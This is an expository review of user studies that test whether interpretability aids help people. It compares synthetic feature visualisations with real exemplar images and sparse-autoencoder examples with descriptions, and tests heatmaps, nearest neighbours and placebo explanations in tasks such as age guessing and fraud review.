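The networks in these experiments are mostly convolutional. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. These sums form a map of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern is present. Filters in the first layer take the pixels as input, and filters in later layers take the maps from the layer before. Early filters therefore tend to respond to stripes, colours and textures, and later ones to parts of objects. In these studies, a unit is one filter together with its map, and its activation for a picture x, written a(x), is the average of the numbers in the map.

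Researchers usually make a feature visualisation by gradient ascent, which searches for the picture with the highest a(x):

1. Start with a picture x of random noise.
2. Calculate the gradient ∇a(x), which gives, for every pixel, how quickly the activation would rise if that pixel's value increased.
3. Change every pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the activation: x ← x + η∇a(x), where η is the size of the step.
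4. Repeat a few thousand times.

On its own, this procedure tends to produce noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly but that people can't recognise. Researchers therefore add constraints, called regularisation, that steer it towards readable images. For example, they shift and rotate the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after small movements can build up. Some units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often make a set of images at once and add a term that rewards variety. For nine images, they maximise a(x₁) + … + a(x₉) + λD(x₁, …, x₉), where D measures how different the images are and λ sets the weight given to that difference. These constraints partly determine what the final image looks like, so an attractive image does not necessarily show accurately what the unit responds to.

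The argument for using synthetic images is that real photographs are ambiguous. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most will probably show birds, and a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beaks, the claws or the sky. A synthetic image should contain only what raises the activation, which in this case is feathers.

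### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this argument in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used a popular visualisation method from Olah and colleagues (2017) and the network it was developed for, Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet). The network had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

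In a typical trial, one side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate a unit very strongly, and the other side shows nine that activate it very little. Two new photographs, the queries, appear in the middle, one from each end of the unit's activation range. To choose the query they think also activates the unit strongly, the participant clicks a number from 1 to 3 that gives their confidence. They then see the correct answer. There is no time limit, and random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

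The queries are always real photographs, and only the references differ between conditions. Participants see synthetic images, real photographs from the extremes of the unit's range, or no references. The researchers made the task as easy as they could to find an upper limit on how much the references can help.

They ran two laboratory experiments. The first covered 45 units and had 10 participants, who all knew about convolutional networks. The second covered 80 units, had 23 participants, 10 of them experts, and also varied the number of references. Much the same team repeated the comparison online in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), with 260 crowdworkers, half of whom saw synthetic references and half real ones.

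| Experiment | References | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment | Nine high, nine low | 82% | 92% |
| Second laboratory experiment | Nine high, nine low | 72% | 91% |
| Second laboratory experiment | One high | 64% | 73% |
| Online repeat | Nine high, nine low | 65% | 84% |

People predicted more accurately with real images than with synthetic ones every time, by 9 to 19 percentage points. The gap varied mostly because accuracy with synthetic images fell by 10 points between the two laboratory experiments, while accuracy with real images hardly changed. Synthetic images did help, since people in the first experiment scored close to chance without any reference images. With real images, people were also more confident, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster when they were correct.

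Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts, who know how to read feature visualisations, and lay people (p = 0.44). Both groups did better with real images. With 23 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. Papers on feature visualisation tend to show units whose images look especially clear, so the first experiment included nine hand-picked units like these. People did slightly better on them than on randomly chosen units, but they still did better with real images than with feature visualisations.

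### Did the real images have an unfair advantage?

The queries are real photographs, so real reference images may have an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the unit. Borowski and colleagues raise this objection and give two replies. First, people mainly want to know how networks behave on natural inputs, so those are the right inputs to test on. Second, advocates of feature visualisation often say that its independence from natural images is a strength because it lets the method show more precisely what a unit responds to. If that extra precision were useful, people should have been better at predicting the unit's response to photographs when they were shown synthetic images.

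These replies justify the choice of task, but they don't show what people learned from the references. Someone who sees nine photographs of birds and then has to choose between a bird and a truck will choose the bird, and will be right whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or sky, without needing to know which. Synthetic images give less help of this kind because they look unlike photographs. The synthetic images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the real references did. The researchers tried stopping the optimisation early to make the activations match, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly any recognisable features.

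People can also get the right answer by elimination, without understanding the unit. Some participants said that if they could match one query to the low references, they chose the other. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this strategy helps. They replaced the high references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal little about what the unit responds to. Chance was 50%, but people scored 60.0% on units from the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% on units from another network, ViT-B/32. With the proper references, people in an earlier study had scored 83% and 80%. For ResNet-50, people could therefore have gained about 10 of the 33 points above chance without seeing a useful example of what activates the unit.

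Elimination inflates the scores, but it can't fully explain the advantage of real images. In the second laboratory experiment, some trials showed only high references, so people couldn't use elimination, and they still did better with real images.

### Hiding part of a photograph

After the 2020 paper, reviewers and audiences asked whether feature visualisations might be better at showing which part of a picture causes a unit to respond. Zimmermann and colleagues designed their 2021 study to answer this. For each trial, the researchers take a photograph that strongly activates the unit, make two copies, and cover part of each with a plain square whose sides are 40% as long as the picture's. In one copy, the square is where it lowers the activation most, and in the other, where it leaves the activation highest. The participant has to choose the copy that activates the unit more.

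The instructions used a picture of a dog and a bird in water, and synthetic reference images full of bird-like shapes. One copy of the picture hid the bird and the other hid the dog. Someone who understood that the unit responds to birds would choose the copy that still showed the bird.

The study drew on 323 crowdworkers. It had five conditions, each with 50 people who passed all the quality checks, and each person saw only one kind of reference:

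- Synthetic: nine feature visualisations.
- Natural: nine real photographs that strongly activate the unit.
- Mixed: five real photographs and four feature visualisations.
- Blurred: the real photographs, blurred everywhere except in the square region that matters most to the unit.
- None: no references at all.

People scored about 60% without references and between 66% and 68% with each of the four kinds of references. The improvement was significant for each kind, but the differences among the four kinds were not. The two lead authors also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

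The researchers also calculated how well someone would do by following a simple rule that uses no information about the unit. They tried four such rules for choosing between the copies:

- Centre: choose the copy whose square is further from the middle of the picture.
- Object: choose the copy whose square hides less of the main object, as judged by three of the researchers.
- Variance: choose the copy whose square covers a plainer region, such as blue sky.
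- Saliency: choose the copy whose square covers a region that people are less likely to look at, according to a model of human gaze.

The object and variance rules did best, with about 63% each. People given references therefore scored only about 4 points higher than they could have by protecting the main object or the busiest part of the picture. Even this gap may overstate the benefit of references, because the object rule's 63% averages the three researchers' separate judgements. A majority vote on each picture would have raised it to about 70%, which is more than crowdworkers scored with any kind of reference.

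These rules work because units in a trained classifier often respond to whatever is prominent in a photograph. Much of a 67% score in this task requires only knowing what photographs are usually about, so the score can be mistaken for evidence that people understood the unit.

### Why real images won one task and tied in the other

The tasks differ in how much a general resemblance between pictures helps. When people choose between two different photographs, anything the correct one shares with the references is a clue, including the setting and the kind of object, and real photographs contain many such clues. In the occlusion task, people choose between two copies of one photograph. Both copies resemble the references about equally, so a viewer has to know which part matters. The real images may have lost their lead because most of their extra information no longer helped. This explanation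 is inferred from the two designs, since neither experiment measured which clues people used.

Synthetic images did not beat real ones in the occlusion task, although the same reasoning predicts that they should have, because they are meant to isolate the important part. This result is more damaging to feature visualisation than the two-photograph result, because the researchers built the occlusion task around the method's supposed strength, while the two-photograph task may have favoured real images.

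The tie is weaker evidence that the two kinds of image are equally informative. The margins of error allow for a true difference of about 5 points in either direction. The task may also have been too hard for differences to show. Even the blurred references, which pointed directly at the important region of each photograph, did not raise scores above those for the other kinds. For many units, hiding one region instead of another made little difference to the activation, and people tended to do better when the difference was large. A fixed square also hides regions imprecisely, since it can cover the eye and most of the dog's face together.

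### Larger and newer networks

Both studies used one network from 2014, and later networks might have suited feature visualisation better. In a 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the two-photograph task with 767 units from nine networks, collecting over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people. The researchers tuned the visualisation procedure to each unit, because settings that work for GoogLeNet often work badly on other networks.

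People scored about 80% with real reference images on all nine networks, and lower with synthetic ones on each of the seven networks where the researchers tested both. The other two were vision transformers, a newer design that does not rely on sliding filters, and the researchers knew of no sound way to make synthetic images, called feature visualisations, for them. Some researchers had expected better images from networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to their input. The synthetic images for one such network helped people more than those for the ordinary version, but real photographs were still far more helpful.

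The 2023 study also found a serious weakness in both kinds of reference. For two networks, the researchers kept the same references but chose less extreme queries, starting with the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply with real references and came close to chance with synthetic ones, even though a picture at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of pictures do. The 92% accuracy in the original experiment therefore measures how well people can sort the extremes of a unit's range, and is little evidence of whether they could predict its response to an ordinary photograph.

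*VITAL* (2025) introduced a feature visualisation method whose images did better in user studies than those of earlier methods. In one part of the evaluation, people judged how well the synthetic images reflected real images that strongly activate the same neuron. Because that test used the real images as the standard, a high rating can't show that the synthetic images are more informative than the real ones.

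Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that people can't solve by eliminating a wrong option. People either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought a feature was active, or described the feature in words. The study included 377 people and six vision transformers. Everyone saw a synthetic image, nine real photographs and heatmaps of those photographs together. This makes sense for comparing networks, but it doesn't show which of the three displays accounted for people's performance. The clicking task would be a good way to compare real and synthetic images, since it tests location as the occlusion task does, without limiting people to two fixed squares.

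### Text examples and written descriptions

Researchers who study language models face a similar choice. They often work with features instead of single units, because one unit may respond to many unrelated things. To find features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature may be active on, say, days of the week or legal language.

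The standard way to explain a feature is to collect the pieces of text that activate it most and have a language model summarise them in a sentence. Since this description is made from examples, the natural baseline is to show people the examples themselves. There appears to be no published experiment in which one group reads the top-activating text, another reads the description, and both predict where the feature will be active. Existing human studies each test either the examples or the descriptions, but not both.

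Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested examples alone. A reader sees five short passages, four of which activate a feature, and has to find the fifth, the intruder. The words that activate the feature are highlighted in the four passages, and random words are highlighted in the intruder. On 56 features from a small language model, readers found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. The authors conclude that people don't need a written interpretation to recognise what activates a feature. The result supports this for many features, but the readers were the authors, and they did not try the task with descriptions.

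The researchers compared people's accuracy on examples with two automated scores for written descriptions of the same features. These scores measure how well a language model can use the description to recognise text that activates the feature. Their correlations with human accuracy were 0.69 and 0.50, so the features people understand from examples are only roughly the ones with good descriptions. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because readers saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature on average.

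Other studies tested descriptions alone. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people each read descriptions of 50 features and chose which of two similar texts would activate each feature. With the best method for writing descriptions, they were right on 43.67 of the 50 on average, or 87%. This figure can't be compared with the 65% for examples, because that study used different features and had readers choose among five texts instead of two. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) compared descriptions in ordinary sentences with descriptions in a structured notation. Its participants wrote phrases they thought would activate each of 12 features. This is a demanding test of understanding, and researchers could run the same test with examples.

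In perhaps the most common human test of neuron descriptions, according to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), raters see the inputs that activate a neuron most and say whether its description fits them. A description can pass this test without telling people anything they could not see in the inputs.

Automated scores are more plentiful, but they are a poor substitute for the missing experiment. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a widely used test in which a language model reads a description and a passage with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the description. Passages that did not activate the feature happened to have more marks. A rule that only counts marks, ignoring the description, reached 96.9% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the language models. The rule required information about how many marks the non-activating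 passages had, but a version without that information still reached 90.5%. Chen shows that a high score on such data is weak evidence for a description, but does not show that published rankings of features are wrong.

The closest thing to a direct comparison also uses a language model as the reader, and unlike the image experiments, it favoured synthetic examples over real ones. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write text that strongly activates a chosen direction inside another model, much as feature visualisation does with images. They tested it on 334 steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, read eight texts from one method and picked the concept from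 ten candidates. It was right for 95.8% of the vectors with the generated text, 92.8% with written descriptions and 61.4% with the best matches from a collection of real text.

Real examples did much worse here, probably because the search did not find good ones. The search covered only 10 million tokens (words or parts of words), and the best match in a collection that small may activate the direction only weakly, or for some incidental reason. When the judge read texts already labelled as expressing the concept, it was right 99.4% of the time. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found the opposite for features from a sparse autoencoder. A language model described those features worse from generated text than from real passages, even though the generated text often activated the features more strongly than anything in the collection.

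## Experiments on judging a model's answers: similar examples, heatmaps and meaningless explanations

People who use a model at work, such as fraud analysts, usually have to judge its answers one at a time. Real examples often help with this task too, but less consistently. In one large comparison, three similar training photographs helped people check labels of everyday objects more than heatmaps did, but made people worse at checking dog breeds. Heatmaps and lists of important features usually added little to the model's answer. When researchers replaced them with random ones, people's decisions hardly changed.

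### Three similar photographs or a heatmap

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a classifier's labels were correct. About half of them judged photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of animals and objects, and the rest judged photographs of 120 breeds of dog. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups, which differed in what else they saw:

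- Confidence alone: nothing more.
- GradCAM: a heatmap from the classifier's last convolutional layer. The method weights each map in that layer by how quickly the score for the label rises with it, then adds the maps together.
- Extremal Perturbation: a heatmap of the small regions that do most to keep the score for the label high. The method searches for the best 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the pixels and combines the results.
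- Salient object: a heatmap from a separate network that finds the main object in any picture. It contains no information about the classifier.
- Nearest neighbours: the three training photographs with the predicted label that lie closest to the new photograph in the classifier's last convolutional layer.

Each person answered 30 scored questions. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had ordinary errors, and a third were adversarial: the researchers had made tiny, calculated changes to the pixels to cause an error. Because two thirds of the labels were wrong, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%.

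| Correct answers | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown neighbours did significantly better than people shown GradCAM or the salient-object heatmap. The paper doesn't report a significant advantage over people shown confidence alone. The difference there is 3.6 percentage points, about two standard errors given the spread within the groups, so its significance is borderline.

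The neighbours could show people things that a heatmap could not. In one trial, the classifier had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The three nearest lorikeets had a distinctive blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so people could see that the label was wrong. In another, the classifier had correctly labelled African hunting dogs that were partly hidden, and close-up neighbours helped people confirm the label. A heatmap often covered the main object whether the label was right or wrong.

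Neighbours did not help with every kind of photograph. When the classifier's confidence was around 50%, people with GradCAM did best, at 75%, and people with neighbours scored 71%. Nguyen and colleagues considered the official label debatable for about 63% of the photographs in this set that people with neighbours got wrong.

The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning experts. The six who used neighbours averaged 76.7%, and the five who used GradCAM averaged 68.0%. This suggests that familiarity with heatmaps doesn't make them as useful as neighbours, but the groups were tiny and none of the experts worked with only the model's confidence score.

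### Why neighbours hurt people's judgements of dogs

With dogs, the neighbours made people more inclined to agree with the classifier. Among the ordinary photographs, half of which had correct labels, people accepted 73% of the labels when shown neighbours and 67% when shown only the classifier's confidence. With neighbours, they accepted more of the correct labels (80% against 75%) but rejected fewer of the wrong ones (33% against 42%). Two breeds can look nearly identical to someone who doesn't know dogs. If the classifier confuses them, the nearest photographs of the wrong breed will seem to confirm its mistake.

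Most of the drop in accuracy came from adversarial photographs. The overall scores imply that people caught about 58% of the model's errors on these photographs when shown neighbours, and 68% when shown only the model's confidence.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do on a realistic mix of ordinary photographs, most of which the classifier labels correctly. They sorted the photographs into six bins by whether the label was right and how difficult the case was, then calculated

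estimated accuracy = Σ (share of real photographs in the bin × people's accuracy in the bin).

Neighbours were also the best display for dogs by this measure, at 82.9%. This was slightly better than the 81.1% scored by a rule that accepts every label with at least 50% confidence and involves no people. The other displays all scored lower than the rule.

This result depends heavily on one bin. Photographs that the classifier labels correctly with high confidence make up 70.9% of the realistic mix, and people accepted 97.5% of those labels with neighbours but only 86.7% with confidence alone. That difference adds about 7.7 points (0.709 × 10.8) to the neighbours' lead. When all six bins count equally, neighbours score slightly lower than confidence alone, 56.7% against 58.3%. The lead on realistic dog photographs therefore mostly reflects a greater willingness to accept labels that are usually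 right, and is poor evidence that neighbours help people notice a wrong breed.

The ImageNet result is more convincing in this respect, because people shown neighbours recognised more of the correct labels than people shown only the model's confidence (89% against 86%) and also caught slightly more of the ordinary errors (63% against 61%).

### Every group had some examples

Before each question, every participant read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three random training photographs of it, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 90% confidence. The group with "confidence alone" therefore also saw examples, and the neighbours group saw six in total.

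The 3.6-point gain on ImageNet therefore measures the benefit of adding three photographs similar to the one in question, and keeping them beside it, for people who have already seen typical members of the class. The benefit of examples over no examples could be much larger, since people who don't know what a lorikeet looks like would presumably learn a lot from the first three. The random photographs may also have made the heatmaps more useful than they would have been alone. The study can't settle either point because it had no group without examples.

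It is also unclear whether people learned anything about the classifier. Someone who compares a bird with three lorikeets can reject the label using only what lorikeets look like, so a field guide might have worked as well. This is a problem for anyone who treats the score as evidence that neighbours explain the model, though not for someone who just needs the right answer.

*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) introduces a method that chooses examples more typical of the predicted class than the nearest photographs are, and has people use them to spot errors. On 50 correctly and 50 incorrectly labelled images, the chosen examples were significantly further from the image being judged than ordinary nearest neighbours were (an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92). The method addresses the problem with the dogs, because a wrongly labelled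 dog may closely resemble a few unusual members of the wrong breed, and a typical member might make the mistake easier to see.

### Explanations with the labels hidden

People can check many labels without any explanation because they already know what the object, such as a goat, looks like. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) prevented this by hiding the names of the classes. Its 19 small studies, with 50 people each and mostly on bird species, tested four methods. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the new picture to prototypes, which are small patches of training images that the network treats as typical of a class.

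In one task, people saw the explanation for a single prediction and decided whether the prediction was right. With GradCAM on birds, they believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the incorrect ones. With ProtoPNet, the figures were 73% and 54%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, meaning that an explanation inclines people to believe the prediction. That is plausible, but the study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations caused the belief or people tend to answer "correct" when they have little information.

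In the other task, people saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the one they thought was right, so guessing would be correct 25% of the time. When the model's prediction was right, people scored 71% with GradCAM, 55% with ProtoPNet, 46% with BagNet and 34% with ProtoTree. When the model was wrong, they scored 26% with GradCAM, about the same as guessing. Yet they could identify the class the model had predicted in 54% of those cases, so the heatmaps helped somewhat in working out the model's choice but barely helped in judging whether it was correct.

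Prototypes, like nearest neighbours, compare the new picture with training images, but here they did worse than GradCAM. One reason may be that people and networks judge similarity differently. People's ratings of how well the patches matched had a correlation of 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores. The same mismatch could weaken a display of nearest neighbours, although whole photographs give people more to compare than small patches do. The ranking of the four methods is also uncertain because each had its own interface, and ProtoTree's was much more complicated than GradCAM's.

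Kim and colleagues measured performance against chance. They argue that a group without explanations would have had no relevant information, because the labels were hidden. This is reasonable for their task, but *HIVE* therefore can't show whether the explanations add anything when the label is visible, as it is for most users.

### A heatmap that gives away the answer

If heatmaps fail to help, the cause might be the methods that produce them or the heatmap format itself. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tried to separate these causes in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* by using hand-written rules to draw an "oracle" heatmap that pointed to the right answer. They gave 43 people with some machine learning experience two tasks about models that detect buses and trains. Both tasks concern a model's behaviour more than the correctness of one answer.

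In the first task, people chose which of two models was more likely to classify a photograph correctly. One model had learned from mislabelled photographs and responded to cars instead. The difference between the two oracle heatmaps always indicated the better model. People who had the oracle throughout scored 75.6% and people without heatmaps scored 67.8%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.249). In the second task, people predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a model's answer. The oracle group scored 68.1% and the group without heatmaps scored 56.9%, and this difference was not significant either (p = 0.171). Neither of the two real methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM, produced a significant improvement.

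With about six people in each of seven groups, the study could easily have missed a useful effect. The margins of error are around 10 points, and the oracle's advantages of 8 and 11 points would be useful if real. A perfect heatmap could therefore still be useful, but the study does show that people may fail to understand one. Participants interpreted the oracle in many different ways, although simple rules had produced it.

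The group without heatmaps also had useful information, since everyone studied 32 example photographs with the models' predictions. In the examples for the blurring task, blurring never changed the model's answer if it had found no bus or train in the original. Five of the six people without heatmaps mentioned this pattern when they described the model, compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or GradCAM and a third of those with the oracle. The numbers are small, but they suggest that heatmaps can distract people from obvious patterns in a model's outputs.

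### Heatmaps from the wrong model, and from no model

A good explanation should affect people differently from a bad one. If a heatmap shows that the model relied on the wallpaper in a photograph, people should trust the model less. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this with 1,058 people who guessed strangers' ages from photographs. The task suits this test because people and models are both fairly good at it, and their answers often differ.

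Some people guessed alone and others saw a model's prediction. Three further groups saw the same model's prediction with a heatmap:

- The strong heatmap came from the model that had made the prediction. It tended to highlight the eyes, lines on the face, and the mouth and nose.
- The spurious heatmap came from a different model. The researchers had trained that model on photographs whose background brightness varied with the person's age, so its heatmaps often highlighted the background as well as the face.
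- The random heatmap came from no model. It highlighted a patch near the edge of the picture, away from the face.

Because the prediction was the same in all three groups, any difference between them must come from the heatmaps.

| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| No model | 10.0 |
| Prediction alone | 8.4 |
| Prediction and strong heatmap | 8.0 |
| Prediction and spurious heatmap | 8.5 |
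| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 |

Seeing the model's prediction helped people, but adding any of the heatmaps made no significant difference. The researchers also showed one group no heatmap but introduced the model as a fallible teammate called Pat, with a cartoon face. That group's average error was 8.0 years, the same as with the strong heatmap.

Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's prediction. The spurious and random heatmaps did not significantly reduce trust, even when the prediction was inaccurate. Afterwards, people rated how understandable and reasonable the heatmaps were on a scale from 1 to 7. The strong heatmaps averaged 5.4, the spurious ones 5.1 and the random ones 4.7, so even the random ones seemed fairly reasonable to most people. Some people noticed faults in the heatmaps but followed the model anyway. One complained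 that the model had failed to recognise the features of the face, but added that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

That participant's reasoning is sensible, because the predictions were just as good with a random heatmap as with a strong one, and distrusting them would have made the guesses worse. The study shows that a bad heatmap doesn't make people distrust a good model. No group saw the spurious model's own predictions, so how people would respond when distrust is justified remains unknown. The study was designed to detect differences of one year, so it could have missed a real difference of half a year between strong and random heatmaps.

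### The same fraud analysts in two experiments

Professionals who know their data might get more from an explanation than lay people guessing ages, who have little reason to study a heatmap closely. Two experiments with the same three fraud analysts tested this. The analysts reviewed card payments that an online shop's model had classified as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiment in three stages. The analysts saw only the details of each payment at first, then also the model's risk score, and finally an explanation of the score as well. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised the suspicion of fraud and green if they lowered it. Three methods produced the lists. SHAP divides the score among the features so that their contributions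 add up to it, TreeInterpreter follows the score through the branches of the model's decision trees, and LIME fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of the payment.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment with several changes to make it more like the analysts' real work:

- The share of fraudulent payments was 15%, as in reality. Jesus and colleagues had raised it to 50%.
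- Analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague instead of having to accept or reject it.
- Each condition had 500 payments. The first experiment had 200 in each condition without explanations and 300 for each method.
- Two new conditions contained placebo explanations. One listed random features from the model, and the other listed irrelevant facts such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.
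- The main measure was the share of possible revenue that the shop lost through wrong decisions.

The new measure counts rejecting a legitimate $100 payment as an $80 loss, partly because the customer may give up on the purchase and partly because they may not return. It counts accepting a fraudulent $100 payment as a $300 loss. It then divides the total loss by the revenue from a perfect set of decisions, including revenue from the customers' future purchases.

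| What analysts saw | First experiment: accuracy | First experiment: seconds per payment | Second experiment: accuracy | Second experiment: seconds per payment | Second experiment: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
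| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant facts | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the first experiment, the score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations appeared to restore much of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score made them faster and more accurate, and adding explanations only slowed them down. The placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones.

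The two results differ less than they seem to. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain from explanations in the first experiment as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. The analysts in that experiment were also most accurate without any help from the model, so it was not strong evidence for explanations.

The new measure can't account for the different outcome, because the second experiment found no gain in ordinary accuracy either. The measure does affect which method looks best, since analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue with it, although neither difference from the score alone was significant. Accuracy is a particularly bad guide at the realistic fraud rate, because someone who accepted every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

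A simple calculation suggests that the change in the fraud rate isn't enough to explain the difference in results either. If only 15% of payments in the first experiment had been fraudulent, and the analysts had caught the same share of frauds and rejected the same share of legitimate payments, their accuracy would have been about 72% with the score alone and 78% to 80% with explanations. Explanations would still have appeared to help. But the fraud rate could also have changed how the analysts behaved. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that people who expect little fraud may do badly when half the payments are fraudulent. This fits the first experiment's overlapping sample, where the analysts classified 77% of payments as legitimate, but it doesn't explain why they would do especially badly with the score alone.

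Results with the score alone changed the most between the experiments. Analysts caught 25% of frauds in the first and 49% in the second, while the share of legitimate payments they rejected fell from 20% to 12%. The first experiment may therefore have made explanations look useful mainly because analysts did badly with the score alone. That condition had only 200 payments, so chance could be a large part of the reason. The gap of about 7 points between the score alone and the three methods combined has a standard error of roughly 4 points. Chance is less likely to have had such a large effect in the second experiment, which had a larger sample.

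Practice is another possibility, because the same people took part in both experiments and by the second had more experience of working with the scores in this kind of test. The option to pass on suspicious payments probably mattered less for accuracy, because analysts used it for only 2% to 3% of payments once they had the score. But it had a big effect on the timings, because the researchers added ten minutes for each payment passed on. With the score, analysts passed on 2.2% of payments instead of 5.9%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved per payment.

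Both experiments also used a fixed order, with the score alone before the explanations. In the second, SHAP was the first explanation and the placebos came last. Analysts took 67 seconds per payment with SHAP and 56 with random features, perhaps because they had learned to ignore the lists. The fixed order makes small differences between the methods hard to interpret. The main negative result is more reliable, because practice should have helped the explanations, which came after the score alone.

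### Do empty explanations satisfy people?

The fraud analysts could tell real explanations from placebos. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions when they had the score alone. This rose to 36% with LIME and 33% with TreeInterpreter, but random and irrelevant explanations brought no such increase. The analysts also rated the information they had as worse with the placebos than with no explanation. Their decisions were no better with the explanations they preferred.

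The explanations in these two placebo conditions were visibly odd. Two studies from 2025 tested explanations that were sensible but empty. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, people solved chess puzzles with advice from an AI assistant. One group got placebo explanations: they were told that the recommended move was the most advantageous one, which they could already assume. A second group got useful explanations that named the tactic, such as using a pawn to attack the king and a rook at once. A third group saw the recommended moves without explanations.

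The researchers expected any coherent explanation to satisfy people more than no explanation. Their questionnaire showed no such difference (p = 0.851 for satisfaction with the assistant), and the no-explanation group's ratings were, if anything, slightly higher. They suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen briefly blurred whenever one appeared.

*Beyond Satisfaction* compared useful, placebo and no explanations on a task that few people know well, choosing the best age to claim a US Social Security pension. Its 189 participants were split equally among the three conditions. They practised on ten cases and then solved ten more without help. People rated the useful and placebo explanations as equally satisfying, but those who received the useful ones made significantly smaller errors in the test than the placebo group (p = 0.0025).

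These studies suggest that people often fail to distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one that sounds sensible, but they don't always prefer an empty explanation to none. Expertise and the kind of placebo both seem to matter. The professional analysts marked down lists of irrelevant facts, whereas most of the people guessing ages gave a fair rating to heatmaps that missed the face. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) ran a related test with language models as readers instead of people, and found that real and placebo texts both raised confidence without improving accuracy.

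### What each control isolates

The age-guessing study and the second fraud experiment included all the conditions needed to break down the gains as described earlier. In the fraud figures below, the real explanation is SHAP.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Age guessing: reduction in error | Fraud review: gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction against no model | Use of the model's answer | 1.6 years | 5.6 points |
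| Random explanation against prediction alone | Presence of an explanation | −0.3 years | 0.5 points |
| Real explanation against random explanation | Content of the explanation | 0.7 years | −0.8 points |
| Real explanation against no model | All of these together | 2.0 years | 5.3 points |

In both studies, the model's answer accounts for most of the total difference, and the differences due to the explanation's presence and content are too small to distinguish from chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues point to an earlier study that could not separate these effects because no condition showed the model's prediction alone. In that study, five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in patients' blood oxygen better with a model and SHAP explanations than on their own.

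The row for content needs careful interpretation because a random heatmap can misdirect people. The random heatmaps in the age study highlighted the edge of the picture, so part of the 0.7 years could come from distraction. A salient-object heatmap is a better control because it highlights the right part of the picture without containing any information about the classifier.

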